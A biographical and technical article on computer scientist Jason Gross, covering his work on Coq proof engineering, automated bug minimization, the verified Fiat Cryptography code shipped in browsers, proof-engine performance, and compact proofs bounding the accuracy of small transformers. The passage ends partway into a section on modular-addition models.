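# Jason Gross: from proof engineering at MIT to co-founding Theorem

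## Proof assistants and Gross's early work on Coq

Jason Gross is a computer scientist who works on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers. He has tried to prove the correctness of small neural networks, AI-written software, and cryptographic code that Google Chrome now runs. Theorem, the company he and Rajashree Agrawal founded in 2025, focuses on verifying AI-written software, according to Y Combinator's *Jobs at Theorem*. Gross learned formal verification using Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq.

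### What it means to prove a program correct

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. For a program that receives two whole numbers, a and b, and returns the larger, a sensible specification requires the result to be at least a, at least b, and equal to one of the two. The last requirement is easy to forget, but without it a program that returns a + b would also meet the specification if neither number is negative, and someone could rigorously prove that program correct.

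A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write proofs and a small trusted core checks every step. In Coq, the program, its specification and a proof might look like this:

```
Require Import Arith Lia.

Definition larger (a b : nat) := if a <=? b then b else a.

Theorem larger_correct : forall a b,
  a <= larger a b /\ b <= larger a b /\
  (larger a b = a \/ larger a b = b).
Proof.
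  intros a b. unfold larger.
  destruct (Nat.leb_spec a b); simpl; lia.
Qed.
```

The theorem is the specification, and "forall a b" makes it apply to every input. The lines between "Proof" and "Qed" are tactics, commands that a person types while watching what remains to prove. Here `intros` fixes two arbitrary numbers and `unfold` replaces the program's name with its definition. Then `destruct` splits the proof into two cases, one where a is at most b and one where b is smaller. In each case `simpl` picks the right branch of the program, and `lia`, a procedure for simple arithmetic, proves what remains.

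Gross's doctoral thesis, *Performance Engineering of Proof-Based Software Systems at Scale* (2021), traces tactics back to LCF, a theorem prover that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. A tactic takes a goal and returns smaller goals, along with a function that turns proofs of the smaller goals into a proof of the original. For example, given the goal "A and B", a tactic can return the goals A and B and a function that combines their proofs.

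In Coq, tactics build a proof term, written in Coq's own language. Statements in that language are types, and a proof of a statement is a program of that type. Coq's core, the kernel, can therefore check a proof by type-checking it, much as a compiler rejects code that tries to negate a piece of text. Tactics can safely be complicated and contain mistakes, because at worst a faulty tactic produces a term that the kernel rejects. People who rely on the theorem have to trust the kernel and the specification, but not the person who wrote the proof.

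A small kernel can still contain errors. The release notes for version 9.1 (Rocq Prover, 2025) list a fix for incorrect "guard checking" that led to inconsistencies. The guard check tests that a recursive definition always terminates, and an inconsistency makes it possible to prove something false.

A tester instead runs the program on some inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A good sample of inputs finds most of the bugs in most software, but according to Gross, some bugs in cryptographic arithmetic appear in as few as 19 out of 2^255 cases. He says that catching one by random testing within twenty years would take over a thousand times as many computers as there are atoms in the solar system. Faster computers would not help, because attackers would have them too and cryptographers would have to move to larger numbers.

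A proof covers all of those cases in one argument, but by the thesis's estimate, hand-written proofs about code typically have 10 to 100 times as many lines as the code itself. Automation reduces the writing, but then computing time becomes the obstacle, as Gross found early on in a project unrelated to software.

### Category theory and parsers at MIT

According to the CV on his MIT page, Gross received a bachelor's degree in mathematics and physics in 2013, then did graduate work in computer science at MIT under Adam Chlipala until 2021. His 2015 master's thesis was on parsers, and his doctoral thesis was on the speed of proof assistants. In his notice for the *Ph.D. Defense of Jason Gross*, he gave the doctoral thesis a second title, "Why is Coq so Slow‽ and How Do We Fix It?"

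The question dates from April 2012, when Gross, still an undergraduate, began entering category theory into Coq. A category consists of objects, arrows between them, and a rule for composing the arrows that obeys a few laws. Mathematicians use categories to state ideas from many fields in one vocabulary. In *Experience Implementing a Performant Category-Theory Library in Coq*, Gross, Chlipala and Spivak (2014) explain that they started the library from scratch, partly so that Gross could learn both the mathematics and the tool, and fully rewrote it at least three times.

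Standard constructions transcribed from the whiteboard ran too slowly in Coq to use, mainly because of the size of the expressions it had to handle. For example, in an early version of the library, the type of functors, which are maps from one category to another, took six arguments: the objects of each category, the arrows of each, and the two categories themselves. Constructions built on functors repeated all six, and constructions built on those repeated them again, so the expressions grew. Once the team packed objects and arrows inside the definition of a category, the type needed only two arguments, and the whole library compiled three times as fast.

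In a larger case, Gross tidied a proof about adjunctions, a weakened form of equivalence between categories, and the proof became much slower. One of its goals (the statement still to prove at some point) had grown to 163,811 words because it included details that a definition should have hidden. Hiding them cut the goal to 1,390 words and the file's compile time from 39 seconds to 3. The file containing the repaired definitions slowed from 7 seconds to 21, though two further fixes each recovered half of that loss. At around 175,000 words, even a simple tactic took about a second, which makes interactive work miserable, and much of the goal consisted of proofs of routine laws whose details could never affect the result.

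The choice of definitions also affected how much had to be proved. In category theory, reversing every arrow in a theorem gives a second theorem, its dual, which needs no new proof on paper. Gross and colleagues wanted Coq to accept the dual by computation alone. This failed at first because reversing a category twice also reversed its proof of associativity twice, which produced a different proof from the original. They fixed this by storing the associativity law in both directions inside every category, so that reversal swaps the two copies. The extra field looks redundant to a mathematician, but together with a few similar changes it let Coq complete a common family of duality proofs by computation. The team could not get this to work for some theorems.

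"Performant" in the paper's title is relative. Gross's library took 490 seconds to compile, while the four others in the comparison took between 21 and 717 seconds. The five libraries cover different material, and Gross's had several heavy constructions that the others lacked, so their total times can't be used to rank them. The before-and-after timings within Gross's library are better evidence for the lesson about size.

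For his master's degree, Gross turned from mathematics to programs. A parser takes a flat string of characters, such as "2+3*4", and finds the tree structure in it. Its specification requires it to be sound, meaning that every tree it returns is a valid reading of the string, and complete, meaning that it finds a reading whenever one exists. In his thesis, *An extensible framework for synthesizing efficient, verified parsers*, Gross (2015) proposed deriving parsers by refinement, starting from the specification and moving towards efficient code while preserving correctness. He used Fiat, a framework for this style of derivation, and demonstrated the method on arithmetic expressions, a small language. He presented mostly automatic proofs only as a possible benefit of the method.

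The companion paper, *Parsing Parses*, presents a general parser with a replaceable "splitting oracle" that proposes places to cut the string. Gross and Chlipala proved the parser correct for any oracle that meets two conditions: its cuts must be real cuts of the string, and if some cut leads to a valid parse, the oracle must propose at least one that does. A programmer who wants more speed can swap in a better oracle and prove only those two facts about it.

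Making the parser terminate took more ingenuity. Coq accepts only programs that always finish, and a naive parser can keep splitting "ab" into an empty string and "ab" forever. The parser therefore gives up when it meets the same task twice, but it might then have missed a valid parse. To rule this out, Gross and Chlipala had to prove that every parse tree can be reduced to one without repeats. They did this by running the same parser on parse trees instead of strings.

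Fiat Cryptography, the project behind the code in Chrome, later used the same approach on a much larger scale, proving a general method once and reusing the proof for many programs.

### Reporting bugs and shrinking them

Large, unusual developments also tend to expose bugs in a proof assistant. Gross says on his CV that he has filed more bug reports against Coq than anyone else, counting from 2012, and in his thesis he thanks the developers for their patience with his "many, many bug reports". Some of the reports concerned speed. Matthieu Sozeau, a Coq developer, added features that the category-theory library needed, and Gross reported the problems he found while using them.

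A failure deep inside a large library makes a poor bug report, because developers must download the project, compile it and work out which parts matter before they can investigate the bug. *Coq Bug Minimizer* (Gross, 2015) describes Gross's script for automatically reducing a failing file to a short, self-contained one with the same error.

Gross, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Test-Case Reduction in Proof Assistants*, describe the mature version with a toy example. A file imports a module named UsefulTactics, defines the numbers zero, one, two and three, and proves a lemma about zero and one with a tactic named `crush`. Suppose that `crush` now triggers a bug in Coq. The minimizer proceeds roughly as follows:

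1. It runs Coq and records the error message. If the suspect is a recent change to Coq, it also confirms that the previous version accepts the file.
2. It deletes everything after the line that fails. Coq has no forward references, so later lines cannot have caused the error.
3. It replaces proofs with `Admitted`, Coq's command for taking a statement on trust. Proofs are the slowest part of almost every file, and removing them early makes every later run quicker.
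4. Moving backwards from the error, it deletes one statement, or one lemma together with its proof, and runs Coq again. If the same error appears, the deletion stands. Otherwise the statement goes back. In the example, the definitions of two and three disappear.
5. It pastes the contents of an imported file into the example and starts deleting again. UsefulTactics contains three tactics, of which only `crush` survives.

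What remains is one tactic, two definitions and the lemma, in a file that needs nothing else.

Deciding what counts as the same error is delicate. Harmless deletions change line numbers and automatically generated names, so the minimizer ignores both. It also treats any two "universe inconsistency" errors as equal, because their wording changes with small edits. Coq raises these errors to block paradoxes such as a set of all sets. Too loose a comparison, however, could leave a file that shows a different bug. To avoid this when someone is reporting a new bug, the minimizer leaves the failing proof script unchanged. Otherwise, it could reduce the whole file to a command that prints the expected message.

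The first version was slow. Gross said it took a few minutes on a thousand lines and a few weeks on 40,000, because the script reran Coq for every change it tried. The later version shrinks each file before pasting in the next, and it runs as part of Coq's routine testing. Coq's developers test each proposed change on a collection of outside projects, and when a change breaks one, an automated assistant on Coq's GitHub page offers to run the minimizer.

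Gross and colleagues examined 191 such runs, on 51 proposed changes. The minimizer produced a smaller test case in 75% of them. Many of the failures had mundane causes, such as expired downloads and misread error messages. Of the 47 successful runs that recorded whether the final file was fully standalone, 42 (89%) produced a standalone file. Those 42 files averaged 31% of the original code, counting the imported code that the minimizer had to paste in. Half were under 114 lines, and the longest had 2,648. The files compiled in 1.25 seconds on average, fast enough for a developer to try one idea after another. Half of all successful runs finished in about 20 minutes, and the slowest took 20 hours.

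The team kept fixing the minimizer in response to the failures they were counting, so the success rate does not describe any single version, and they present the figures as a demonstration that the approach is feasible. None of their six research questions covers how much sooner a developer fixes a bug with the smaller file.

Gross joined Coq's core development team in June 2021. His listed duties were stress testing, bug reporting, the minimizer and compatibility. Four months earlier he had become a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. Coq had been fully renamed Rocq by version 9.0, which Rocq Prover (2025) dates to 12 March 2025. Rocq Prover's *Core Team* page still lists Gross among the core developers, who govern the project, and its *Infrastructure* page lists him as a maintainer of the bot that starts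 the minimizer.

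## Fiat Cryptography and the cost of large proofs

When a browser opens a secure connection, it agrees on a secret key with the server, and the server proves its identity with a digital signature. The two sides then use the key to encrypt everything else they send. Key agreement and signing happen only once per session, but Chlipala (2022) points out in *Fiat Cryptography* that their speed still matters because browsers open so many short connections.

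Both stages commonly use elliptic curves, which require arithmetic modulo a large prime, where only the remainder on division by the prime matters after each operation. The popular curve Curve25519 uses the prime 2^255 − 19, and P-256 uses one just below 2^256. Processors handle 32 or 64 bits at a time, so a program must split each number into several pieces, called limbs, and carry between them. The program's running time also must not depend on the secret numbers, because an attacker could measure it.

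The fastest way to do all this depends on the prime and the processor, so experts used to write the code by hand for each combination. In *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2019) surveyed cryptographic libraries for bugs and stopped after finding 26. About two-thirds involved the handling of limbs. In one library, one line out of 16,184 repetitive ones added a carry to the wrong variable. Comments in OpenSSL's P-256 code wrongly stated that certain sums could not overflow. In a discussion of that bug, which Erbsen and colleagues reproduce in their slides, a developer admitted "Got math wrong" and attached a fix, but someone found a counterexample to the fix. The discussion ended after a later version passed about six billion random tests, which is weak evidence against bugs as rare as these can be.

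Proofs about such code were repetitive in the same way. An earlier team had verified multiplication modulo 2^255 − 19 and modulo 2^127 − 1, and the larger prime took 27 times as many annotations, even though the algorithm was the same. Andres Erbsen, Jade Philipoom, Gross, Robert Sloan and Chlipala decided to prove the general algorithm correct once and generate the code for each prime from it. They called the project Fiat Cryptography.

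### Reduction without division

Division is slow, and for many primes there is a way around it. Take arithmetic modulo 13. Since 16 = 13 + 3, the numbers 16 and 3 leave the same remainder, and each 16 inside a larger number can become a 3. Starting from 200:

- 200 = 12 × 16 + 8, which becomes 12 × 3 + 8 = 44.
- 44 = 2 × 16 + 12, which becomes 2 × 3 + 12 = 18.
- 18 = 1 × 16 + 2, which becomes 1 × 3 + 2 = 5.

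200 = 15 × 13 + 5. Counting the 16s in a number takes no work in binary, because the last four bits are what is left over and the other bits are the count.

In general, the prime has the form s − c, where s is a power of two and c is small. Any number a + s·b equals (a + c·b) + b·(s − c). The last term is a multiple of the prime, so a + c·b has the same remainder as the original number. For 2^255 − 19, s is 2^255 and c is 19.

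On a 64-bit processor, the usual choice is five limbs of 51 bits, with weights 1, 2^51, 2^102, 2^153 and 2^204. Five times 51 is 255, so the split at 2^255 falls between two limbs and again takes no work. Multiplying two such numbers produces 25 products of limbs, ten of which have a weight of 2^255 or more. For example, the limbs of weight 2^102 and 2^204 give a product of weight 2^306, which is 2^255 × 2^51. The program multiplies this product by 19 and adds the result to the limb of weight 2^51.

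The result may still be larger than the prime, as 18 was larger than 13. This is harmless in the middle of a calculation, as long as every limb fits in its word.

### From a general algorithm to C code

The team wrote the general algorithms for numbers represented as lists of (weight, value) pairs. The number 95, for example, could be the list (16, 5), (1, 15), because 16 × 5 + 1 × 15 = 95, or the list (1, 5), (10, 9). To multiply two numbers, the program multiplies every pair in one list by every pair in the other. Given a short lemma, the Coq proof that this gives the right product takes one line and covers any number of limbs, any weights and any prime. A separate function, with its own proof, moves each value to the limb where it belongs.

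This program would be far too slow to run in a browser, because it spends its time building and searching lists. The next stage is partial evaluation, in which Coq carries out in advance every step that doesn't depend on the unknown inputs. If Coq knows that two numbers have three limbs each, but not what the limbs contain, a general function for adding lists shrinks to this:

```
n1 = a1 + b1
n2 = a2 + b2
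n3 = a3 + b3
```

No lists or loops remain, and the general proof still applies because Coq has only simplified the general program.

So far the numbers are ideal integers, which can't overflow. A third stage, bounds inference, uses the range of each input to compute a range for every intermediate result. Suppose a1 and b1 are each at most 2^31. Their sum can reach 2^32, one more than a 32-bit word can hold, so n1 gets 64 bits. If a2 is at most 2^31 and b2 at most 2^30, n2 fits in 32 bits. The team proved this stage correct too, so a program that passes through it cannot overflow on inputs within the stated ranges.

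P-256 needed a second general algorithm because its prime does not suit limbs with spare bits. The team used Montgomery reduction, which adds a multiple of the prime that makes the lowest limb zero, then drops that limb. They reused most of the library for lists of pairs.

Finally, a short printing program writes the result as C. The proof stops just before this step, so users must trust the printer and the C compiler. When Erbsen and colleagues first ran their P-256 code, it gave wrong answers because gcc 7.1.1, a widely used compiler, had translated it incorrectly. They also relied on compilers to keep the running time independent of secrets.

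### Speed and adoption

Erbsen and colleagues timed the main operation on Curve25519, multiplying a point on the curve by a secret number, on an Intel processor:

| Implementation | Processor cycles |
|---|---:|
| amd64-64, hand-written assembly | 151,586 |
| Fiat Cryptography, 64-bit, with an extra optimisation | 152,195 |
| HACL*, another verified library | 154,982 |
| curve25519-donna, hand-written 64-bit C | 168,502 |
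| Fiat Cryptography, 64-bit | 174,637 |
| Fiat Cryptography, 32-bit | 310,585 |
| curve25519-donna, hand-written 32-bit C | 529,812 |

The extra optimisation multiplies one of the inputs by 19 instead of multiplying the much longer product by 19. The team added it by hand for this one prime, with a proof that it doesn't change the result. They warn that a small change in compiler or processor could reorder the fastest entries.

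Fiat Cryptography's best time for adding points on P-256 was 1,143 cycles. OpenSSL's C code took 1,151, and its assembly code took roughly 550 to 650. The paper describes assembly's lead as modest, which is fair for Curve25519 but not for P-256, where assembly was about twice as fast.

The team also generated code for 80 primes found in the archives of an elliptic curve mailing list. Their code ran 1.25 to 10 times as fast as code that used GMP, a general-purpose library for large numbers. GMP does not generate separate code for each prime, so much of the gain probably comes from specialization. Writing and checking 80 specialized versions by hand would have been impractical.

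An early version of Fiat Cryptography generated code fast enough to persuade the maintainers of BoringSSL, the cryptographic library behind Chrome, Android and most of Google's servers, to adopt it. They first replaced their 32-bit C code for Curve25519. Later they generated a 64-bit version without consulting the MIT team and combined it with hand-written code that looks up precomputed values. The combination was more than twice as fast as their existing assembly code, which they then retired. The new Curve25519 code first shipped in Chrome 64, and the P-256 code in Chrome 65. The maintainers kept the faster P-256 assembly as an option for servers, where they can patch bugs quickly.

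Gross interned at Google in 2018. In 2019, the Fiat Cryptography team estimated that about half of the secure connections browsers opened worldwide used its generated code. *Towards a Scalable Proof Engine* (Gross, Erbsen and colleagues, 2024) reports that code from Fiat Cryptography ships with all major browsers and mobile operating systems.

Gross later estimated that the project had taken fifteen person-years, and he now hopes AI-written proofs will reduce that kind of effort. Computer time was also part of the difficulty. In 2019, generating the code for one prime took anywhere from tens of seconds to a whole night, and for some larger primes Coq timed out or ran out of memory.

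### Why proofs slow down faster than programs grow

In his doctoral thesis, Gross argues that this is typical. The time to check a proof about a program almost always grows at least quadratically with the program's size, and often cubically or exponentially.

Gross's most extreme example is generating code for subtraction. It took about 14 seconds for numbers of two machine words, just under a minute for four, and about 20 hours for eight. From about a hundred such runs, he extrapolated that 17 words would take over four million years. On the largest examples he tested, Coq spent less than 0.002% of the time generating the code and the rest confirming that it matched the output of the verified generator.

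Such a check can become very slow if Coq expands definitions in the wrong order. For instance, a program can confirm that the factorial of 1,000 equals itself by noticing that the two sides are identical, but it could also compute both. Gross fixed the subtraction example with a 21-character command that changes the order. Before the fix, the curve he fitted showed each extra word multiplying the time by about eleven. Afterwards, each extra word multiplied it by about 1.2, which is still exponential growth but manageable at these sizes. Finding the command required detailed knowledge of Coq's internals.

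Rewriting, the replacement of an expression by an equal one, was a harder problem. Fiat Cryptography uses it constantly, for example to turn n + 0 into n. Suppose the rule is f(x) = g(x) and the expression is f(f(x)). Coq's standard tactics prove two steps:

1. f(f(x)) = f(g(x))
2. f(g(x)) = g(g(x))

The expression g(x) already appears three times, and each further step would copy it again. A program with n variables and one rewrite for each needs n steps, and each step restates a large part of the program, so the proof grows roughly as n². Gross found that checking such a proof took about one second for 250 nested variables. On his fitted curve, it would take 10 seconds for 800 and 100 seconds for 2,500. He expected the real code generator to need hundreds of thousands of steps for a few hundred variables, which would be much worse.

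Giving each repeated expression a name and referring to it by that name can make the proof short, but Coq still takes quadratic time to check it. For every name, Coq goes through the whole statement substituting the definition, even where the name doesn't occur. Fixing this would require deep changes to Coq.

Proof size is only one of six bottlenecks that Gross and colleagues identified in Coq's rewriting tactics. They tried two of these tactics on the Fiat Cryptography code, with the following results:

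| Limbs | `setoid_rewrite` | `rewrite_strat` |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 90 seconds |
| 3 | 3.5 hours | 10 minutes |
| 4 | out of memory | 70 minutes |
| 5 | not reported | 11 hours (extrapolated) |
| 10 | not reported | 6 millennia (extrapolated) |
| 17 | not reported | 1,000 times the age of the universe (extrapolated) |

The longest extrapolations rest on only four measurements, so their exact figures are unreliable. But Curve25519 needs five limbs on a 64-bit processor, and 11 hours is already too slow for everyday use. Lean, another proof assistant, took just under a minute with one limb, but with two limbs it had not finished after four hours.

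### A rewriter with its own proof

Gross's solution was to stop recording the steps. Using a technique called proof by reflection, he and his colleagues wrote a rewriter as an ordinary program inside Coq and proved one theorem about it, that for every expression it accepts, the output has the same meaning as the input. To simplify an expression, a tactic translates it into a syntax tree, which a Coq program can inspect. Coq's kernel then runs the rewriter on the tree, and the tactic translates the output back into an ordinary expression. The proof consists mainly of a reference to the general theorem, however many rewrites took place, because Coq accepts the result of a computation without a written record of it.

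Users state each rewrite rule as a normal Coq theorem, such as n + 0 = n, prove it, and pass the list of rules to a command that builds a rewriter for them.

The idea came from earlier work in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, where the rewriter ran as a separate program outside the proof assistant and users had to trust the translation and its result. *Accelerating Verified-Compiler Development with a Verified Rewriting Engine* (2022) describes how Gross and his co-authors avoided this by writing their rewriter in Coq's own language, so that the kernel can run it. This meant they had to prove that it always terminates. They also had to preserve shared expressions. When they made the older code generator copy each shared expression wherever it occurred, a 15-second job for P-256 ran out of memory on a machine with 64 GB.

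In a test with nested variables, Coq's standard tactics timed out at a few hundred variables, while the new engine handled 5,000 in about 10 seconds. For Fiat Cryptography, Gross and colleagues report code generation 10 to 1,000 times as fast as in the original pipeline. The largest speedups come from a version translated into the programming language OCaml, which runs about ten times as fast as the engine does inside Coq. That version can generate 32-bit code for P-521, a curve with a 521-bit prime, in under four minutes, but its users must also trust the translation and the OCaml compiler.

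The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the baseline. In his thesis, Gross improved the old method of partial evaluation before comparing it with the new one. Inside Coq, the new engine was about ten times slower for small primes and roughly equal for the largest. Only the OCaml version was clearly faster, by about ten times for primes of around 300 bits.

The engine also simplified the library. To get acceptable speed from Coq, the team had written their algorithms in continuation-passing style, where a function passes its result to another function instead of returning it. Proofs about this style were so painful that at one point the team kept two versions of most algorithms and proved them equivalent. With the engine, they could delete the continuation-passing versions. They could also support new hardware by proving new rewrite rules.

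### The search for a scalable proof engine

A faster rewriter removes one obstacle, but another usually appears soon after. In *10 Years of Superlinear Slowness in Coq*, Gross and Erbsen compare this to whack-a-mole. They argue that fixing a slow proof almost always requires knowledge of the proof engine, the part of a proof assistant that builds proofs, and almost never requires knowledge of the theorem. They attribute most of the slowness to methods that worked for small proofs but weren't designed for large ones. They call for a common set of benchmarks and a new engine with predictable performance.

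The 2024 paper develops that call into a research agenda. Gross had written most of the rewriter's code, starting from a prototype by Erbsen. In the paper, he and Rajashree Agrawal, who also worked with him on proofs about neural networks, recast the rewriter as a first component of a scalable proof engine. They asked what it would take for verification to keep up with the largest computations people run, such as a language model with 500 billion parameters. They estimated that verifying such a model at the usual ratio of proof to code would take 10^12 to 10^13 lines, at least a million times as many as the largest existing projects. They called this a wild extrapolation, and the ratio comes from conventional software, which has little in common with a neural network.

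Even in cryptography, the rewriter is slow for large primes. Gross and colleagues estimate that generating code for a 3,072-bit prime, which has uses in Bitcoin, would take between a week and a month. The finished code would have about 42,000 lines, but the intermediate version would have about 11.5 million because the rewriter and the bounds analysis run as separate stages. Combining the stages should help, but the team had not yet done it.

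The rewriter also handles only part of Coq's language. It does not support most dependent types, which are types that depend on values, such as "list of length n". It also cannot call ordinary tactics to check the conditions attached to a rule. This design cannot be extended to all of Coq, because it needs a function that turns syntax trees back into the expressions they represent, and defining that function for all of Coq within Coq would make it possible to prove something false. Gross and colleagues propose generating a more limited function for each task, but they had not built this either.

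Chlipala later supervised another MIT thesis on the problem, *Prototyping a Scalable Proof Engine* (Rosario, 2025). It presents a design whose running time grows only linearly with several important variables, and an implementation that illustrates it. Rosario knew of no widely available proof engine with strong performance guarantees, and found no agreement among researchers on what good performance would mean.

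## Compact proofs about neural networks

Gross was involved in AI safety by 2021, when he joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By 2024 he was leading a project that applied his experience with proofs to neural networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, without running them on every input.

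In an early 2025 podcast interview, Filan's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross gave two reasons for using proofs. A proof covers rare inputs that testing can miss, and it gives a powerful automated system a target that is hard to cheat. When one AI model explains another in words, people struggle to judge how far to trust the explanation, but they can measure how short a proof is and how much it proves. The project began with the first aim and shifted towards the second because proofs about networks turned out to be very hard to get. In the slides for an October 2024 talk, Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), the team asked whether, if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, people could build a trustworthy automated system for explaining how models behave.

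Gross devised the proof strategies and wrote the formal proofs. Rajashree Agrawal helped set the project's direction, and Lawrence Chan led the writing and designed the measure of understanding. Thomas Kwa and Euan Ong extended the early experiments to longer inputs, while Chun Hei Yip, Alex Gibson and Soufiane Noubir worked on other case studies. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, funded the work.

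### From an explanation to a proof

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, a large set of numbers, until the network performs well. The algorithm the network uses is implicit in those weights rather than written by a person. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the weights into an algorithm that people can understand. They often test an explanation by deleting or scrambling the parts of the network that it leaves out and checking whether the behaviour survives. An explanation consisting of the whole network would pass this test perfectly, as Gross points out, so a good measure also has to reward brevity.

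A compact proof starts with a program that takes a model's weights and outputs a number. A separate mathematical argument shows that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the model's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular model therefore proves a lower bound on that model's accuracy. Gross and his co-authors wrote the programs in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and the arguments on paper rather than in a proof assistant. The arguments assume exact real numbers, but computers round, and the team left this small gap for future work.

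The argument is the same for every model, so checking a proof takes roughly as long as running the program. This excludes the time researchers spend finding the explanation. Proofs are also judged by their tightness, which is how close the bound comes to the true accuracy.

Running the model on every possible input gives a perfectly tight bound on its accuracy but takes the most computation. Claiming that the model is at least 0% accurate takes no computation, but this bound is vacuous because it is true of every model. Running the model on half the inputs can prove a lower bound of at most 50%. An explanation is useful if it gives a better bound than running the model on a portion of the inputs would with the same amount of computation.

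### The largest of four numbers

The team chose about the simplest task they could find, Max-of-K, in which a model reads K whole numbers and outputs the largest. In the main experiment, K was four and the numbers ran from 0 to 63. The model had a single attention head, which gave each number a weight and combined information from the numbers in those proportions. The model then used the result to score each of the 64 possible answers and output the one with the highest score. The team trained 151 such models from different random seeds, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

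All 151 models worked in much the same way. On average, each number received about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller integer. For the input 12, 50, 49, 30, this gives 50 about 77% of the attention and 49 about 23%. The head copies whatever it attends to, so 50 gets the highest score. Copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest of four random numbers is that small in only about 0.01% of inputs.

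There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Gross says running a model on all of them takes about a minute and a half, but each additional number in the input multiplies the work by at least 64.

The team needed only one insight to avoid this exponential growth, that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single number. For the input 5, 40, 12, 30, the program checks simpler inputs with the same largest and last numbers and only one other number, such as 5, 40, 5, 30 and 12, 40, 12, 30. The last number needs separate treatment because the model produces its answer at that position. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 5 and 12 interferes no more than the worse of the two alone. If the model is right on all the simplified inputs, it must also be right on the original. The program also assumes the worst possible order instead of trying every order.

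The simplified versions involve at most three different numbers, however long the input is, so the number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, here 64^3. This "cubic" proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3% with about four million times fewer operations than brute force. The team also tested it on 604 other models with longer inputs or a larger vocabulary. For inputs of 20 numbers, it took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy. Brute force on inputs of that length would have taken about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

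Still shorter proofs cannot handle the largest number, the last number and a third number together. They handle two at a time and combine the worst cases, which may contradict each other. Suppose two quantities are 0 and 10 when a number they share is 1, and 10 and 0 when it is 2. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives 0. The team reduced this problem by averaging one quantity for each value of the shared number and moving that average into the other quantity before taking minimums, which gives the correct 10 here. On the real models, this raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% for about the same number of operations.

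In total, the team tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 shorter variants. These are four of them:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cheaper bound on attention | 2^21 | 31.6% |

The team measured understanding by counting the free parameters each proof left unexplained. Brute force left about 2^30, the cubic proof 2^14, and the shorter proofs 2^12 or 2^13. Shorter proofs seem to require more understanding, though this is partly true by definition, since the program has to check whatever the explanation leaves out.

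Comparing different models under the same strategy gives better evidence. Some strategies assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. Among the 151 models, those that fit this assumption better tended to get tighter bounds from equally long proofs. In the strategy with the clearest trend, how well a model fit the assumption accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds. The team acknowledged that the proofs did not lead to any qualitatively new insights into the models.

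### Structureless noise

The steep fall in the table's last row comes from parts of the model that do almost nothing. Attention scores form a 64-by-64 grid, with one row for each possible last number and one column for each number the model might attend to. The last number hardly matters, so the rows are nearly identical. This makes the grid nearly rank one, meaning that a single list of 64 scores almost reproduces it. Its largest singular value, which measures the strength of its main pattern, is about 7,800, and the next largest is about 13.

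The remainder is small and looks random, but a proof has to show that it is harmless. The model stores the grid as a product of four smaller matrices. Multiplying them out would show that the remainder is small. To avoid that work, the program must bound the irregularities in each matrix separately and allow for them all reinforcing one another. Similarly, 10,000 random numbers that are each 1 or −1 usually add up to a total within a few hundred of zero, but without looking at them, one can guarantee only that the total is within 10,000 of zero.

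Gross and his co-authors call this problem structureless noise, or structureless errors. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked why they didn't just multiply the matrices. Gross agreed that this is computationally feasible, even in large networks. But larger networks have nonlinear steps between the matrices, and a program would have to consider all the ways those steps might interact. He compared the problem to explaining how a person grows. A complete proof would also have to show that nothing in the body acts as a poison, and some poisons are lethal in tiny doses.

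### Proofs or best guesses

ARC doubted that strict proofs could overcome this problem. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the paper, welcomed the results but called provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to account for every possible interaction between parts of a network, including those irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Proving an absence of structure is also hard in general. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no reason to expect anything else.

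ARC proposes heuristic explanations, in which one assumes there is no structure until someone points it out. For example, the best guess is that a given digit of π has a one in ten chance of being any particular value, and anyone who finds a pattern can revise that guess. Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the Max-of-K model that roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. The estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven lower bounds did, but unlike those bounds, they can be too high.

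ARC scores these explanations by adding two kinds of surprise, both measured in bits: how much the explanation assumes, and how surprising the behaviour still is given the explanation. ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, each of the 256 input combinations contributes one bit, for a total of 256. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which is true for three-quarters of random inputs, reduces the total to about 107. A full explanation, that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise in the output. Proof length and tightness, by contrast, have different units, so they don't add up to a single score.

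Gross likes the idea of using proofs for the structured parts of a network and statistical estimates for the rest. He told Filan that he started with proofs because he understood them better and because mathematicians have long agreed on what counts as a proof and how to combine them. Statistical arguments raise additional questions, such as whether to treat two paths through a network as independent when they share a matrix.

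Gross had found no fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs, but he thought the networks might have to change. Developers could retrain a network to suppress noise that serves no purpose. For noise from parts that are useful elsewhere, they might replace a random arrangement with a systematic one that is easier to bound.

### Modular addition and group operations

The Max-of-K models lacked multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers of nonlinear units, or neurons, that most transformers contain. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which Gross co-authored, addresses this harder component. Its models add two numbers and give the remainder when the sum is divided by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

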